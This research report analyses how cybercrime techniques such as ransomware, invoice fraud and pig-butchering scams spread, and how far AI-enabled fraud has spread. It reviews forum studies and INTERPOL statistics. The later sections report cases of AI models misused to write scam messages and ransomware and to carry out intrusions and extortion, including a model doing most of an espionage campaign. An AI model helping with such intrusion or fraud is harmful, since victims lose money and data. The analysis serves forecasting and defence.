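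Loss estimates also suggest strong growth, though the size of the increase is less certain than the headlines imply. RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026) compares UN estimates for 2023 and 2025. The 2023 estimate was $18–37 billion for victims in East and Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2024). The 2025 estimate was $88.3–114.1 billion and also covered Australia and New Zealand, according to *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026).

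The top of the later range is 3.1 times the top of the earlier one, but the bottom is only 2.4 times that figure, so "at least tripled" is too strong. Australians report losing about 2 billion Australian dollars a year to scams, so the larger area probably accounts for little of the rise. Both estimates cover all scams, whoever ran them. UNODC also depends on governments' voluntary contributions for most of its budget, so it has something to gain from high estimates. Even with these allowances, a 2.4-fold increase in two years is hard to attribute to groups relocating.

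Enforcement therefore seems to have affected the location, size and visibility of centres more than the amount of fraud they commit. Amerhauser and Goodwin expect recent pressure to produce smaller, scattered sites that attract less attention. The comparison has no control group, so the industry might have grown even faster without the raids. Some of the raids were also for show, so they don't test what real enforcement can do. For example, GI-TOC's researchers suspect that Myanmar bombed a compound in November 2025 to gain a larger share of the profits.

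China's own campaign against scams is a better test. The government passed a law against telecom fraud in 2022, promoted an app for reporting scams, and says it has intercepted 4.7 billion scam calls since the beginning of 2024. Han thinks the pressure made it harder to operate inside China and pushed many groups abroad. Others have stayed and now defraud only foreigners, hoping that Chinese police will leave them alone. This is now common enough that the police run campaigns telling citizens that scamming foreigners is also a crime.

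## What predicts how fast a technique spreads, and where

The three comparison crimes spread at very different speeds. Bitcoin, bank accounts and an idle gambling industry help explain why individual crimes spread as they did, but a forecaster assessing a new technique needs a list of factors to check for any crime.

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, supply one. They treat a new cybercrime as a start-up company and divide its growth into six parts, which ransomware can illustrate:

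- Preconditions must exist before anyone can try the crime. For ransomware they were computers holding files that people couldn't do without, and encryption that victims couldn't undo.
- Barriers to entry keep out people who would like to try. Early offenders had to write their own program and find a way to collect the money.
- Paths to scale lead from a few victims to thousands, for example by taking on affiliates. Rival groups usually explore several paths at once.
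- Bottlenecks slow a crime that already works. Somebody has to negotiate with each large victim, and somebody has to launder each ransom.
- Weak defence lets the crime continue. Many victims had no usable backups, and Western police couldn't arrest gangs working from Russia.
- Saturation sets the ceiling. Gangs compete for the same vulnerable companies, and more of those companies refuse to pay.

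Offenders differ most from start-ups in their finances. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of security researchers at Cambridge University, describes offenders as running a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A technique that earns money from its first few victims therefore has a large advantage over one that needs months of investment.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* points out that the criminal underground has no research funding and few of the skills research requires, so offenders mostly adapt mature products made for lawful customers. The preconditions for a new crime therefore tend to appear in public, sometimes years ahead, as Bitcoin did, which makes them much easier for forecasters to track than the criminals themselves.

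### The three crimes side by side

| | Ransomware | Business email compromise | Pig-butchering scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented case | 1989 | About 2009 | 2019 at the latest |
| First sale as a service | 2015 at the latest | About 2017 | 2021 at the latest |
| Victims on three continents | 2013 at the latest | 2014 at the latest | 2021 at the latest |
| Own category in official statistics | 2015 at the latest | 2013 | 2021 |
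| Years from first case to three continents | 24 | 5 | 2 |

Each crime spread faster than the one before, but their starting dates aren't comparable, so the trend is weak evidence that the next will take only a year. Popp's disk was one person's experiment, while the Chinese scams of 2019 were already a business. If the count for ransomware starts with Bitcoin in 2009, and pig-butchering scams ran for a few years before anyone described them, all three crimes took roughly two to five years to spread. That range is a reasonable initial estimate for a technique whose preconditions are in place, if it spreads at all.

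None of the three crimes clearly had a first sale before it had victims on three continents, unless Reveton counts as the first ransomware service. Sellers seem to have arrived after a crime had proved profitable. They then increased the number of people who could commit it.

The next table checks six commonly suggested predictors against the same three histories.

| Predictor | Ransomware | Business email compromise | Pig-butchering scams | Held every time? |
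|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale as a service | Yes, for the growth after 2015 | No, wide use came first | Yes, from about 2021 | No |
| Easy cash-out | Yes, once Bitcoin existed | Partly: easy transfers, scarce accounts | Yes, through USDT and hired launderers | Roughly |
| Low skill | Only once services existed | Yes | Yes, for most workers | No |
| Shared language | Of little importance | Probably | Yes at first, then hired speakers | No |
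| Existing criminal networks | Yes: hijacked computers and forums | Yes: advance-fee fraud | Yes: online gambling | Yes |
| Official protection | Probably, for some gangs | Little sign of it | Yes, for large compounds | No |

Collier, Clayton and colleagues argue in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that illegal markets have generally reached a large scale only where somebody built shared infrastructure and rented it out, so that customers needed no technical skill. Business email compromise is an exception that spread without being sold as a service, because offenders who forged invoices could already use email and the banks. For a new technique, it is therefore better to ask whether offenders can get everything they need, from criminals or ordinary companies, without building it themselves. For cloned voices they mostly can, apart from the accounts to receive the money.

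Rented criminal infrastructure is also fragile. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee, and found that much of the work was dull computer maintenance. Some operators burned out and shut their services down. Forecasters can't assume that a new service will still exist in a year.

How easily offenders can cash out, or turn what they steal into usable money, comes closest to a general predictor of how a technique spreads. *Plug and Prey?* tracked eight anonymous online markets over six years, from Silk Road to AlphaBay, to see which parts of a cybercrime were for sale. Most were available on at least one market, but often with little choice and modest sales. Cash-out services had the most listings and the highest revenue. This suggests offenders most need outside help with cashing out, though the market data don't include private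 deals.

It is hard to judge from news reports how much skill an attack required. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that almost every cybercrime gets called sophisticated, even very ordinary ones, because the people describing it have reasons to exaggerate. For example, a company that lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attacker was highly skilled than if the attacker was a novice using a rented tool. Forecasters who take the word at face value will overestimate the skill barrier and expect too little spread.

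### Techniques that stalled

Two predictors more or less held in all three crimes, but the table includes only crimes that spread, so it can't show whether the same predictors were also present in crimes that didn't. Suppose offenders tried 20 techniques and three spread, all with an easy cash-out. If 12 of the 17 failures also had an easy cash-out, then only 3 in 15 such techniques spread, or 20%, against 15% for all techniques. If only one of the failures had it, the figure is 3 in 4, or 75%, but the table would look the same.

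*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes an economy in which offenders constantly try new business ideas, most of which fail. Its example of an experiment then under way is selling plagiarised term papers as a service. The few ideas that bring in a lot of money attract competitors, and soon anyone can buy the tools. The paper gives ransomware and fake antivirus software as examples, though the fake antivirus business has since collapsed.

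Fake antivirus programs pretended to find a virus and charged the user to remove it. *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross et al., 2011) puts the revenue of three such businesses at more than $130 million. Victims paid by credit card, so the sellers needed banks and payment companies to process the charges. When card companies and police put pressure on the processors in 2011, the sellers lost their way of collecting payment and sales fell sharply, even though they still had customers, partners and working software. Programs that locked the screen and demanded a prepaid voucher filled much of the gap over the next two years.

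Secret cryptocurrency mining in web browsers failed for a different reason, which is that it earned too little. In September 2017 the company Coinhive released a few lines of code that made visitors' computers mine Monero while they looked at a web page, and it kept 30% of the proceeds. Offenders put the code on thousands of hacked sites because it needed almost no skill, worked in every language and paid out directly in cryptocurrency. The predictors in the table made it an excellent candidate for fast spread. But *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (Rüth et al., 2018) estimated that all of Coinhive's users together mined only about $250,000 worth a month. Each visitor brought in a tiny fraction of a cent. Coinhive closed in March 2019, after the price of Monero fell by more than 80% and the business was no longer profitable.

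Extortion by flooding websites with traffic also had early success. In 2003 and 2004 a gang in Russia threatened to knock British bookmakers offline before big sporting events, and several paid. The method still exists, but it never grew as ransomware did. An offender has to keep attacking for as long as the victim refuses to pay, which ties up the attacking machines, whereas a ransomware gang can lock a company's files once and move on to another victim. Companies can also now buy protection that absorbs the traffic.

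In these cases, easy cash-out looks necessary for a crime to last, since fake antivirus software shrank without it, but it clearly isn't enough. The list should also include how much offenders make from each victim relative to the work involved, and how much of their capacity each victim uses up. Using a cloned voice to order a payment does well on both, because one call can bring in more than a million dollars and takes only minutes.

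Even this list of failures is biased towards the famous ones. Coinhive became known because it had thousands of users for a year and a half. Techniques that a few people try briefly and abandon usually go unrecorded, so the true proportion of techniques that spread is unknown and probably lower than any list of recorded cases implies. Anderson and colleagues meant their six parts to explain failures as well as successes, and they fit these cases. Fake antivirus software met better defence, website extortion hit a bottleneck, and browser mining had a low ceiling. However, the right part is much easier to identify afterwards than in a technique's first month.

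### Why some groups adopt and others don't

Research on armed groups has an advantage over most research on crime because its data include groups that didn't adopt a new method. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Michael Horowitz (2010) used such data to study why some groups took up suicide bombing after Hezbollah and other Lebanese groups made it notorious in the early 1980s.

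Suicide bombing costs little, yet many groups never used it. Horowitz argues that the difficulty is organisational. A group has to recruit and prepare people who will die, which may conflict with the methods its experienced members know. If he is right, groups with long-settled methods should find the tactic harder to adopt than young groups do. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA both had decades of bombing experience, and neither adopted it.

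Horowitz found that groups were more likely to adopt suicide bombing if they had the organisational capacity to make the change, and if they had links to groups that already used the tactic. For example, in December 1992 Israel deported about 400 Palestinians, many of them Hamas members, to southern Lebanon, where they spent months in contact with Hezbollah. Hamas carried out its first suicide bombing in April 1993.

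The links between groups may have been a sign of interest in the tactic as much as a cause of its adoption, because groups that already wanted to use it may have sought out those who knew how. Connections that the groups did not choose, such as the deportation of Hamas members to Lebanon, are better evidence that links spread a tactic.

The finding about links probably carries over to crime. Existing criminal networks were the most consistent predictor in the table, and ransomware affiliates carry methods with them when they move between gangs. But a fraud group can buy a tool from a stranger, whereas an armed group could hardly get a willing bomber that way, so links should matter less where a working product is on sale. They should matter most for steps that offenders can't easily buy, such as finding reliable mules.

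If Horowitz's point about settled methods also applies to pig-butchering scams, some of the most automated scams will come from places that never had a compound. Chatbots can now do much of the writing that trafficked workers do. A compound's landlord, who earns money by renting space to groups with hundreds of staff, has little reason to encourage the change, but small new groups without dormitories or guards have a strong reason to make it. This is only an analogy, and large groups have more money to experiment with.

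### Source countries

The best worldwide picture of where offenders work comes from a survey of investigators and intelligence staff who track profit-driven offenders, reported in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024). The survey excluded academics and writers who only study offenders. Of the 245 people contacted, 92 completed it between March and October 2021.

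The survey covered five types of crime: technical products and services, attacks and extortion, data theft, scams, and cashing out. For each type, the experts named up to five countries as the most significant sources and rated each country from 1 to 10 on its offenders' impact, professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for a type is its average rating multiplied by the share of experts who named it, scaled to a maximum of 100. The overall index combines the five scores in a similar way.

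| Rank | Country | Overall score | Highest-scoring type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 58.4 | Technical products and services (82.2) |
| 2 | Ukraine | 36.4 | Technical products and services (53.0) |
| 3 | China | 27.9 | Technical products and services (40.2) |
| 4 | United States | 25.0 | Data theft (30.4) |
| 5 | Nigeria | 21.3 | Scams (52.2) |
| 6 | Romania | 14.8 | Data theft (22.5) |
| 7 | North Korea | 10.6 | Attacks and extortion (25.3) |
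| 8 | United Kingdom | 9.0 | Cashing out (21.6) |

Countries' specialisms are more useful to a forecaster than their ranks. A forecaster expecting a new kind of malware should look first at Russia and Ukraine. Nigeria scores 52 for scams and only 8 for technical products. The United Kingdom is in the top eight mainly because of cashing out, as one would expect of a large financial centre.

Because a country's score depends on how many experts name it, the index partly measures reputation. Experts who named Ghana rated the impact of its offenders at 8.57, higher than for any other country in the top 15 except Russia, but Ghana ranks 13th because few experts named it. Only eight of the experts came from Africa and three from South America, compared with 39 from Europe. Bruce and colleagues also found a slight, inconsistent tendency for experts to rate their own countries higher.

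The index's top 15 also leaves out Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, although a hub was forming in the region during the survey and scam compounds were already operating there. The survey question was about where offenders were based, whatever their nationality, so the compounds should have counted, but some experts may have attributed them to China. A survey like this shows where experienced investigators have already found offenders, so forecasters need other evidence to spot a new hub.

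Why do some countries become hubs? The University of Oxford's *World-first “Cybercrime Index” ranks countries by cybercrime threat level* gives a popular theory, that skilled people who can't find good jobs turn to crime, and describes testing it as the next stage of the research. Earlier tests exist, but nearly all of them locate machines. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces*, review the main ones:

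| Explanation | What earlier tests found |
|---|---|
| Corruption | More attacking computers in countries with high corruption, in two studies |
| Jobs | More spam from countries with higher unemployment |
| Infrastructure | More attacks from countries with more bandwidth or more internet users |
| Preparedness | Possibly fewer attacks from countries with better cybersecurity |

An offender in Romania can send spam through hijacked computers in the United States, with links to fake websites in China. The tests would record this spam as coming from the United States. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own study has the same problem on a larger scale. They mapped a public blocklist of over 600 million internet addresses and found that cybercrime is closely associated with economic development, in ways that differ between rich and poor countries. But development also brings data centres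 and fast connections, which offenders can rent or hijack from anywhere. The total is also suspiciously large, at about one in seven of all IPv4 addresses. Such blocklists include address ranges not assigned to anyone, which probably make up most of the total.

The theories about skills, jobs and corruption are plausible, but the cross-country evidence for them is mostly about computers. Evidence from smaller places suggests that networks matter. Hall and Ziemer (2023) mention clusters of offenders in Ostroveni, a district of the Romanian city of Râmnicu Vâlcea, and in the Bijlmer district of Amsterdam. National conditions can't explain why one Romanian district became a cluster, because the rest of the country has the same laws and much the same schools and wages. Networks of neighbours who teach and recruit each other can explain it.

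Lazarus and Soares (2025), in *From business centres to hustle kingdoms*, study illegal academies in West Africa that train people in online fraud, and see them as a response to economic hardship. Their account combines two of the theories, because poverty brings in the students and an existing criminal network teaches them. If such an academy taught a new AI tool, many offenders could learn it at once.

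Hall and Ziemer set out eight conditions that may produce a hub and apply them to Ghana and Nigeria. Both countries already had large fraud industries, so the exercise has the same weakness as the three reference cases. Looking for the eight conditions in countries with little cybercrime would be more informative.

Official protection matters most for crimes that need buildings. Loughlin (2026) argues in *Digital Crime, Dirty Money and the State* that Southeast Asia's scam industries have become integral to how people there hold and contest political power. This goes further than bribery, because an official who depends on scam money for influence won't be satisfied with another source of cash. A group that uses a cloned voice to order payments needs a few laptops and doesn't need that protection. It could therefore operate from far more countries, and a forecaster can rule out very few of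 them for lack of official protection.

### Target countries

Rich countries have more to steal, and one study that Chen and colleagues review found more attacks on countries with higher output per person and better digital infrastructure. The simplest way to test this for a single crime is to compare a country's share of victims with its share of the world economy. The victim shares below are Check Point's for the third quarter of 2026, and the output shares are rounded figures for 2024.

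| Country | Share of ransomware victims | Share of world output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | 26% | 1.6 |
| Germany | 5% | 4% | 1.2 |
| Canada | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| Italy | 4% | 2% | 2 |

Economic size explains most of the difference between the United States and the others. The ratios for the smaller countries are rough because Check Point's shares are whole numbers, but they are not clearly higher for English-speaking countries. By contrast, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia account for 66% of incidents in the CyberPeace Institute's older collection but under a third of world output. Part of that gap may be real, but a collection built from public information is likely to include more cases reported in English.

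Language should matter more for frauds that require talking to the victim. Pig-butchering groups, for example, probably reached new countries partly in the order they could hire speakers of the local language. AI translation removes much of that limit. Countries whose language few foreigners speak, such as Finland or Hungary, may therefore see the largest proportional increase in fraud, from a low starting point.

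Payment systems also affect which countries offenders can profit from. Brazil's central bank launched the instant payment service Pix in November 2020. Kidnappers soon began seizing people for a few hours and forcing them to transfer money by phone, and in 2021 the central bank limited most night-time transfers to 1,000 reais. Kidnapping for quick cash was an old crime in Brazil, but Pix raised the amount a victim could hand over. Forecasters can track when instant payment services launch and when new limits on them take effect.

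Offenders also avoid victims in countries whose police can reach them. Some scammers in China, for example, defraud only foreigners. Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings and stop if they find Russian or another language of the former Soviet Union. Even a rich country can therefore stay almost free of a crime that is common elsewhere if the main offenders live there.

Differences in reporting also distort comparisons between target countries. Another study in Chen and colleagues' review found that countries with more political freedom, better infrastructure and less organised crime were more likely to report malware infections. These countries may have more infections, or may only be more willing to report them.

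### Industries

The industries a technique spreads to depend on how offenders make money from it. If it stops victims from working, the cost of downtime predicts who will pay, which is probably why Akira favours manufacturers. If offenders only steal files, the cost of downtime doesn't help predict targets, and the likely ones are organisations that hold other people's secrets, such as law firms and clinics.

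A company's exposure to fraudulent payment orders depends on its payment routines. The exposed companies often pay new suppliers, pay varying amounts, and let one person release the money. Property firms, builders and universities fit this description. Many companies confirm new bank details by phone, a check that criminals can target with cloned voices. The check still works if the employee calls a number already on file, but industries where staff accept confirmation from whoever calls them are newly exposed. A forecaster could identify these industries by asking a few dozen finance departments about their procedures.

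A technique can reach an entire industry in a day through a shared supplier. In February 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. The company paid $22 million. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm from the attack. A count of attacks would include only one victim, in business services or in healthcare depending on who classified it. Analysts forecasting spread by industry should therefore list the few suppliers that most companies in an industry depend on, and treat a successful attack on any of them as an attack on the industry.

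## How far AI-enabled techniques have spread so far

Forecasters need to know how far AI-enabled techniques have spread before applying these predictors to them. Three techniques are documented well enough to compare with the older crimes: scam messages written or translated by a language model, cloned voices and faces used in payment and investment fraud, and intrusions in which an AI system does part of the hacking or extortion.

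| Milestone | AI-written messages | Cloned voices and faces | AI-assisted intrusion and extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented case | 2023, in a pig-butchering scam | 2019, at a British energy firm | 2025, against at least 17 organisations |
| First sale as a service | 2023, the chatbot WormGPT | 2024 at the latest, to scam groups in Southeast Asia | 2025, ransomware written with AI |
| Victims on three continents | 2025 at the latest | 2025 at the latest | Not established |
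| Own category in official statistics | No | No | No |

The last row may not change for years, because police mostly count crimes by legal offence, and a payment order given in a cloned voice is already counted as fraud. A new law can give police a separate offence to record, as with sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people). South Korea passed new laws on these in 2024 after more than 800 reported cases, many of them involving students and teachers, according to INTERPOL's *Asia and South Pacific Cyber Threat Assessment Report 2025/2026*.

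### AI-written and translated messages

Victims seldom know whether a person or a program wrote to them, and the first documented case came to light through an offender's mistake. In August 2023 Sophos reported that a pig-butchering scammer posing as an online admirer had sent a target a long message explaining that its writer was a language model and had no feelings. The scammer had evidently pasted in a chatbot's reply without reading it.

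WormGPT, a chatbot advertised for writing fraudulent emails, went on sale the same year. It may have offered little of its own. A forum member quoted by Dupont and colleagues dismissed it as a middleman between the customer and ChatGPT. The date it went on sale is therefore better evidence of demand for such a tool than of its use.

AI developers have better evidence of use because they can see what offenders ask their models to do. In June 2025 OpenAI reported closing accounts, probably run from Cambodia, that had used its models to translate fake job offers into English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. A scam centre would struggle to hire speakers of all six languages. In August Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Anthropic's model Claude for writing romance-scam messages to people in the United States, Japan and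 South Korea.

Each developer sees only how its own models are used and chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to recognise scams up to three times as often as offenders used it to run them. That ratio reflects well on the company, but the amount of fraud could still be large because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week.

Companies receive these messages too. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes fraudulent payment emails in which AI copies an executive's tone, signature and company jargon, but gives no count. This is probably the most widespread of the three techniques and certainly the hardest to measure.

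### Cloned voices and faces

In 2019, the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary because he believed he was talking to his superior at the German parent company. The claim that software produced the voice comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, so the case does not firmly establish that criminals were using cloned voices by 2019.

The best-known case came five years later, in January 2024, when an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud until a video call with what seemed to be several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee then transferred 200 million Hong Kong dollars (about $25 million) to five bank accounts in 15 payments.

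Hong Kong police concluded that the offenders had prepared the video beforehand from public recordings. The fake colleagues gave instructions and hardly interacted with the employee, so the offenders did not need software that could hold a conversation. To collect the money, they needed five accounts that could receive an average of $5 million each.

The method reappeared in Singapore in March 2025, when a finance director joined a Zoom call with imitations of the company's chief executive and finance chief. The company nearly lost $499,000, about 2% of what Arup lost. Known corporate targets, including those in the New York indictment, now span engineering, energy, hospitals and pet food.

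Investment fraud that uses fake videos can spread with less work than executive impersonation, because one video can deceive thousands of people, while a fake executive has to resemble a particular company's staff. In Uganda, a fake video of a prominent public figure promoted an investment scheme that took more than $2 million, according to INTERPOL. Two fake trading platforms, Optcoin and AfriQuantumX, used fake videos of national leaders and social media influencers. Including the earlier cases in Europe and Asia, criminals have now used the technique on three continents.

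Offenders can also buy the tools. By October 2024, UNODC had identified more than ten sellers of deepfake software who catered to scam groups in Southeast Asia. It also found that mentions of deepfakes on forums and Telegram channels popular with offenders in the region had risen by 600% between February and June of that year. In Africa, the identity-checking company Smile ID, which sells protection against deepfakes, counted seven times as many deepfake incidents in the last quarter of 2024 as in the second. UNODC's figure is for mentions only, and Smile ID's is for attempts the company detected. Neither figure includes the starting number.

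AI-generated faces may eventually do more harm by helping offenders open bank accounts than by deceiving people on video calls. INTERPOL reports that offenders combine real personal data with AI-generated material to open bank accounts, take out mobile loans and register SIM cards, and that the hotspots in 2025 were Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania. The evidence comes from Sumsub, another company that sells identity checks. If it is right, AI has begun to ease the shortage of bank accounts that probably held back business email compromise, a change that counts of fraudulent calls would miss.

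### Intrusion and extortion

In 2024 a Japanese court convicted a man with no technical background of using AI to create malware, but nobody is known to have been attacked with it. Anthropic's August 2025 misuse report contains the first well-described attacks on real victims. An offender used Claude to help break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude also helped the offender choose which stolen files to use as leverage and draft the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. The offender threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting the victims' files, as some ransomware gangs now do.

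The same report describes a seller in the United Kingdom who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write it without Claude. This is the clearest published example of AI supplying a skill that an offender lacked.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 targets, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points, and that only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

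Researchers have read this report in different ways. Dupont and colleagues call it thorough and contrast it with the claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* stresses that the attackers used AI to coordinate common open-source tools, and cites critics who pointed to the high failure rate. Both readings are compatible with the facts in the report, and a method that often fails can still be profitable if each attempt costs little. Anthropic has mixed interests in the report, which makes the company look vigilant and its product powerful but also shows that criminals and spies used the product.

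The developers' cases show that these things have happened, but not how often. Anthropic published too little about where the victims were for a forecaster to date the third milestone. Police reports add little. INTERPOL describes PromptLock, ransomware that uses a language model to write its own code, as an emerging strain, but acknowledges a few pages later that it is a concept from academic research. INTERPOL also calls ransomware linked to Qilin and Akira "AI-driven" without giving evidence, much as the withdrawn MIT paper did for Akira.

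### Experiment and doubt on 21 forums

The two studies of criminal forums give a better idea of how common AI use is, at least among people who post. Dupont and colleagues studied 163 threads from January to July 2025, containing 2,264 messages from 21 forums. Some of the forums are open and meant for beginners, while others, such as Exploit and RAMP, admit members by invitation or after vetting. The researchers coded the threads by hand and rated the expertise shown as low in 40%, medium in 28% and high in 32%.

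The most common theme, with 24% of the coded passages, was the misuse of ordinary commercial AI. Of the 61 threads that mention legal tools, 32 mention ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude. Members liked open-weight models because nobody could monitor their use, but several complained that these were far weaker than the commercial ones.

Another 23% concerned the market for criminal AI. Sellers offered ready-made chatbots, help with running a private model, and custom work. One advertised a system that would phone victims in several languages and pass them on to the customer's call centre. Buyers often suspected that the chatbots were ordinary models under a new name, and one warned that a seller could use such a tool to steal whatever its customers stole.

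Members also proposed new uses, such as rehearsing a fraudulent call with a chatbot or having an AI negotiate with ransomware victims. The ideas for fraud were more developed than those for malware. In March 2025 Exploit opened an AI section at members' request, and one member complained that the forum was lagging behind.

Doubts about AI made up 18% of the coded passages. Half of these came from members who thought AI was overrated, often because it produced faulty code. Others disliked the flood of machine-written posts, or warned that AI companies keep records and cooperate with the police. A few suspected that their own scepticism was a way of protecting their jobs.

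Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity", with a small core of innovators who had not yet reached a critical mass. As support, they cite the size of their starting pool, 692,333 posts on 170 forums. The messages they kept make up 0.3% of that pool, which understates interest in AI because they left out AI-generated sexual images, automated cryptocurrency trading and lists of free tools. Their search also favoured threads about AI, so it would miss an offender who uses a chatbot every day but posts only about bank accounts.

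### Bulk fraud and AI coding help

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, covers a longer period and a larger archive of more than 100 million posts. A keyword search found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. Removing threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, left 97,895.

The researchers closely read about 3,200 of these threads. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics a statistical model had found. A small language model had flagged the other 2,603 as discussions of vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

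The method of choosing threads affected the findings. The threads that the language model picked were longer and more obviously about AI, and on their own would have suggested that offenders were mainly interested in coding. The random threads showed far more of the routine uses. A security firm that publishes only its most striking finds could mislead its readers in the same way.

Up to the end of 2025, offenders in these threads used AI mostly in schemes that earn very little per attempt and so need volume. They filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, produced ebooks, ran social media bots and kept up romantic or sexual conversations with many people at once. Much of this still took manual work, because platforms remove accounts that look automated and victims notice odd replies. One member of a romance-fraud forum described using a cloned voice for messages and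 a fake face for occasional video calls, but discussion of cloned voices in company fraud was mostly about news stories.

The study found little change in the skill offenders need. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code, while beginners could not tell why the code failed when it did. Beginners also had less to gain because they could already get working scripts from other offenders for little or nothing. The study found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software flaw, and it attributes part of the delay to developers' safeguards.

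Some members thought AI was making fraud less profitable. They complained that people had grown suspicious of online strangers, that Google's AI summaries were taking visitors from their websites, and that lonely people were turning to chatbots for company. A type of fraud can therefore become more common while each offender earns less.

The researchers then extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. From January 2026, forum members began using Claude widely for coding, at about the same time as legitimate programmers did. They used it mostly to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and beginners still struggled. Some members used AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, for dull administrative work. Scammers sold other offenders fake access to Claude.

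The number of threads matching the keywords rose from around 2,600 a month before mid-December 2025 to around 11,000 a month afterward. Some of the increase may come from keyword noise or a change in the archive. The researchers read only 575 threads from the later sample, so their account of 2026 is based on less reading than their account of the previous three years.

### Where the 55% comes from

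In August 2026, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa", which might surprise a forecaster who had read only the forum studies. Muncaster reported that AI-driven cybercrime "now accounts for 55%" of the continent's reported digital crime.

The 55% figure in INTERPOL's African assessment is almost certainly the share of responding countries whose police see AI at least occasionally, although the assessment describes it as a share of cases. It comes from a survey that INTERPOL sent to 49 African countries, of which 36 replied. The assessment breaks it down into 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently", and its chart also lists "rarely", "never" and "not sure". These answers fit a question about how often police see AI, and "occasionally" could not describe a single crime. The percentages also match counts of countries, since 17 of 36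 is 47% and 3 of 36 is 8%.

The difference is large. Suppose all 36 countries have the same number of cases, and AI is involved in 40% of them in the three countries where respondents answered "frequently", 5% in the 17 where they answered "occasionally" and 1% in the other 16. The overall share would be about 6%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because respondents weren't told how many cases counted as "occasionally".

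INTERPOL had done something similar in June with its Asian survey, presenting a share of countries as a share of crimes. More than half of the 18 countries that replied said that cybercrime made up over 30% of their recorded crime, but INTERPOL (2026) headed its announcement with the statement that cybercrime accounts for over 30% of recorded crime "across the region". Outsiders cannot recalculate the figure by weighting the countries because, as Insurance Journal noted, INTERPOL did not name them.

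Police may also misjudge how often offenders use AI. According to the African assessment, most frontline officers have had no training in recognising AI-generated material, and only 22% of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. Untrained officers could overlook a cloned voice or wrongly blame AI for an ordinary scam.

The African assessment also gives AI a larger role in sextortion, in which offenders threaten to publish intimate images, than the evidence supports. It attributes a surge in sextortion largely to AI and cites 600,000 detections by the security company TrendAI. Most of these were mass emails from Phorpiex, a network of infected computers that was already sending such threats in 2019. The senders only pretend to have images, so they don't need AI to generate any.

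The assessment also says that reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of victims from 35,000 to 87,000, mainly because of AI-assisted scams and similar methods. These figures appear to come from two police operations. INTERPOL credited Operation Serengeti in 2024 with identifying about 35,000 victims and $193 million in losses, and Serengeti 2.0 in 2025 with identifying nearly 88,000 victims. An operation that covers more cases will find more victims whether or not offenders use AI.

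The Asian assessment does not estimate AI's share of crime. Police ranked "misinformation, manipulation, and deepfake-related crimes" fourth by number of cases, behind online scams, password-stealing malware and ransomware, and ahead of business email compromise. That category combines fraud, political falsehoods and sexual images, so its rank is little evidence of how common any one technique is. The assessment's timeline of AI-driven incidents also includes all of UNODC's upper estimate of $37 billion for scams in the region, most of which may not have involved AI.

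### How much of the clash is real

| Source | Period covered | Who it observes | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | January–July 2025 | Members of 21 forums | What they say about AI |
| *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* | November 2022–July 2026 | Members of open forums | What they say about AI, and uses they describe |
| INTERPOL, Africa | 2025 | Police in 36 countries | How often they see AI in cases |
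| INTERPOL, Asia and South Pacific | January 2024–March 2025 | Police in 18 countries | Which crimes they record most |

Reading the 55% as a share of countries resolves most of the conflict. Police in 20 African countries can see AI in some of their cases even though most members of hacking forums remain unimpressed by it.

The sources also cover different offenders. Police hear from victims, and African countries report online scams more than any other crime. Forum studies also found AI most useful for online scams, but the offenders who write to those victims often work in scam centres or small local groups that have no reason to post on a hacking forum. The professional groups behind frauds like the one at Arup also seem to be largely absent from the forums. Forum studies are therefore better evidence about hackers and small-time fraudsters than about scam centres. Forum members who have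 found a profitable use for AI may also keep quiet about it, although Hughes, Collier and Thomas argue that a real breakthrough would have produced tools and guides for sale.

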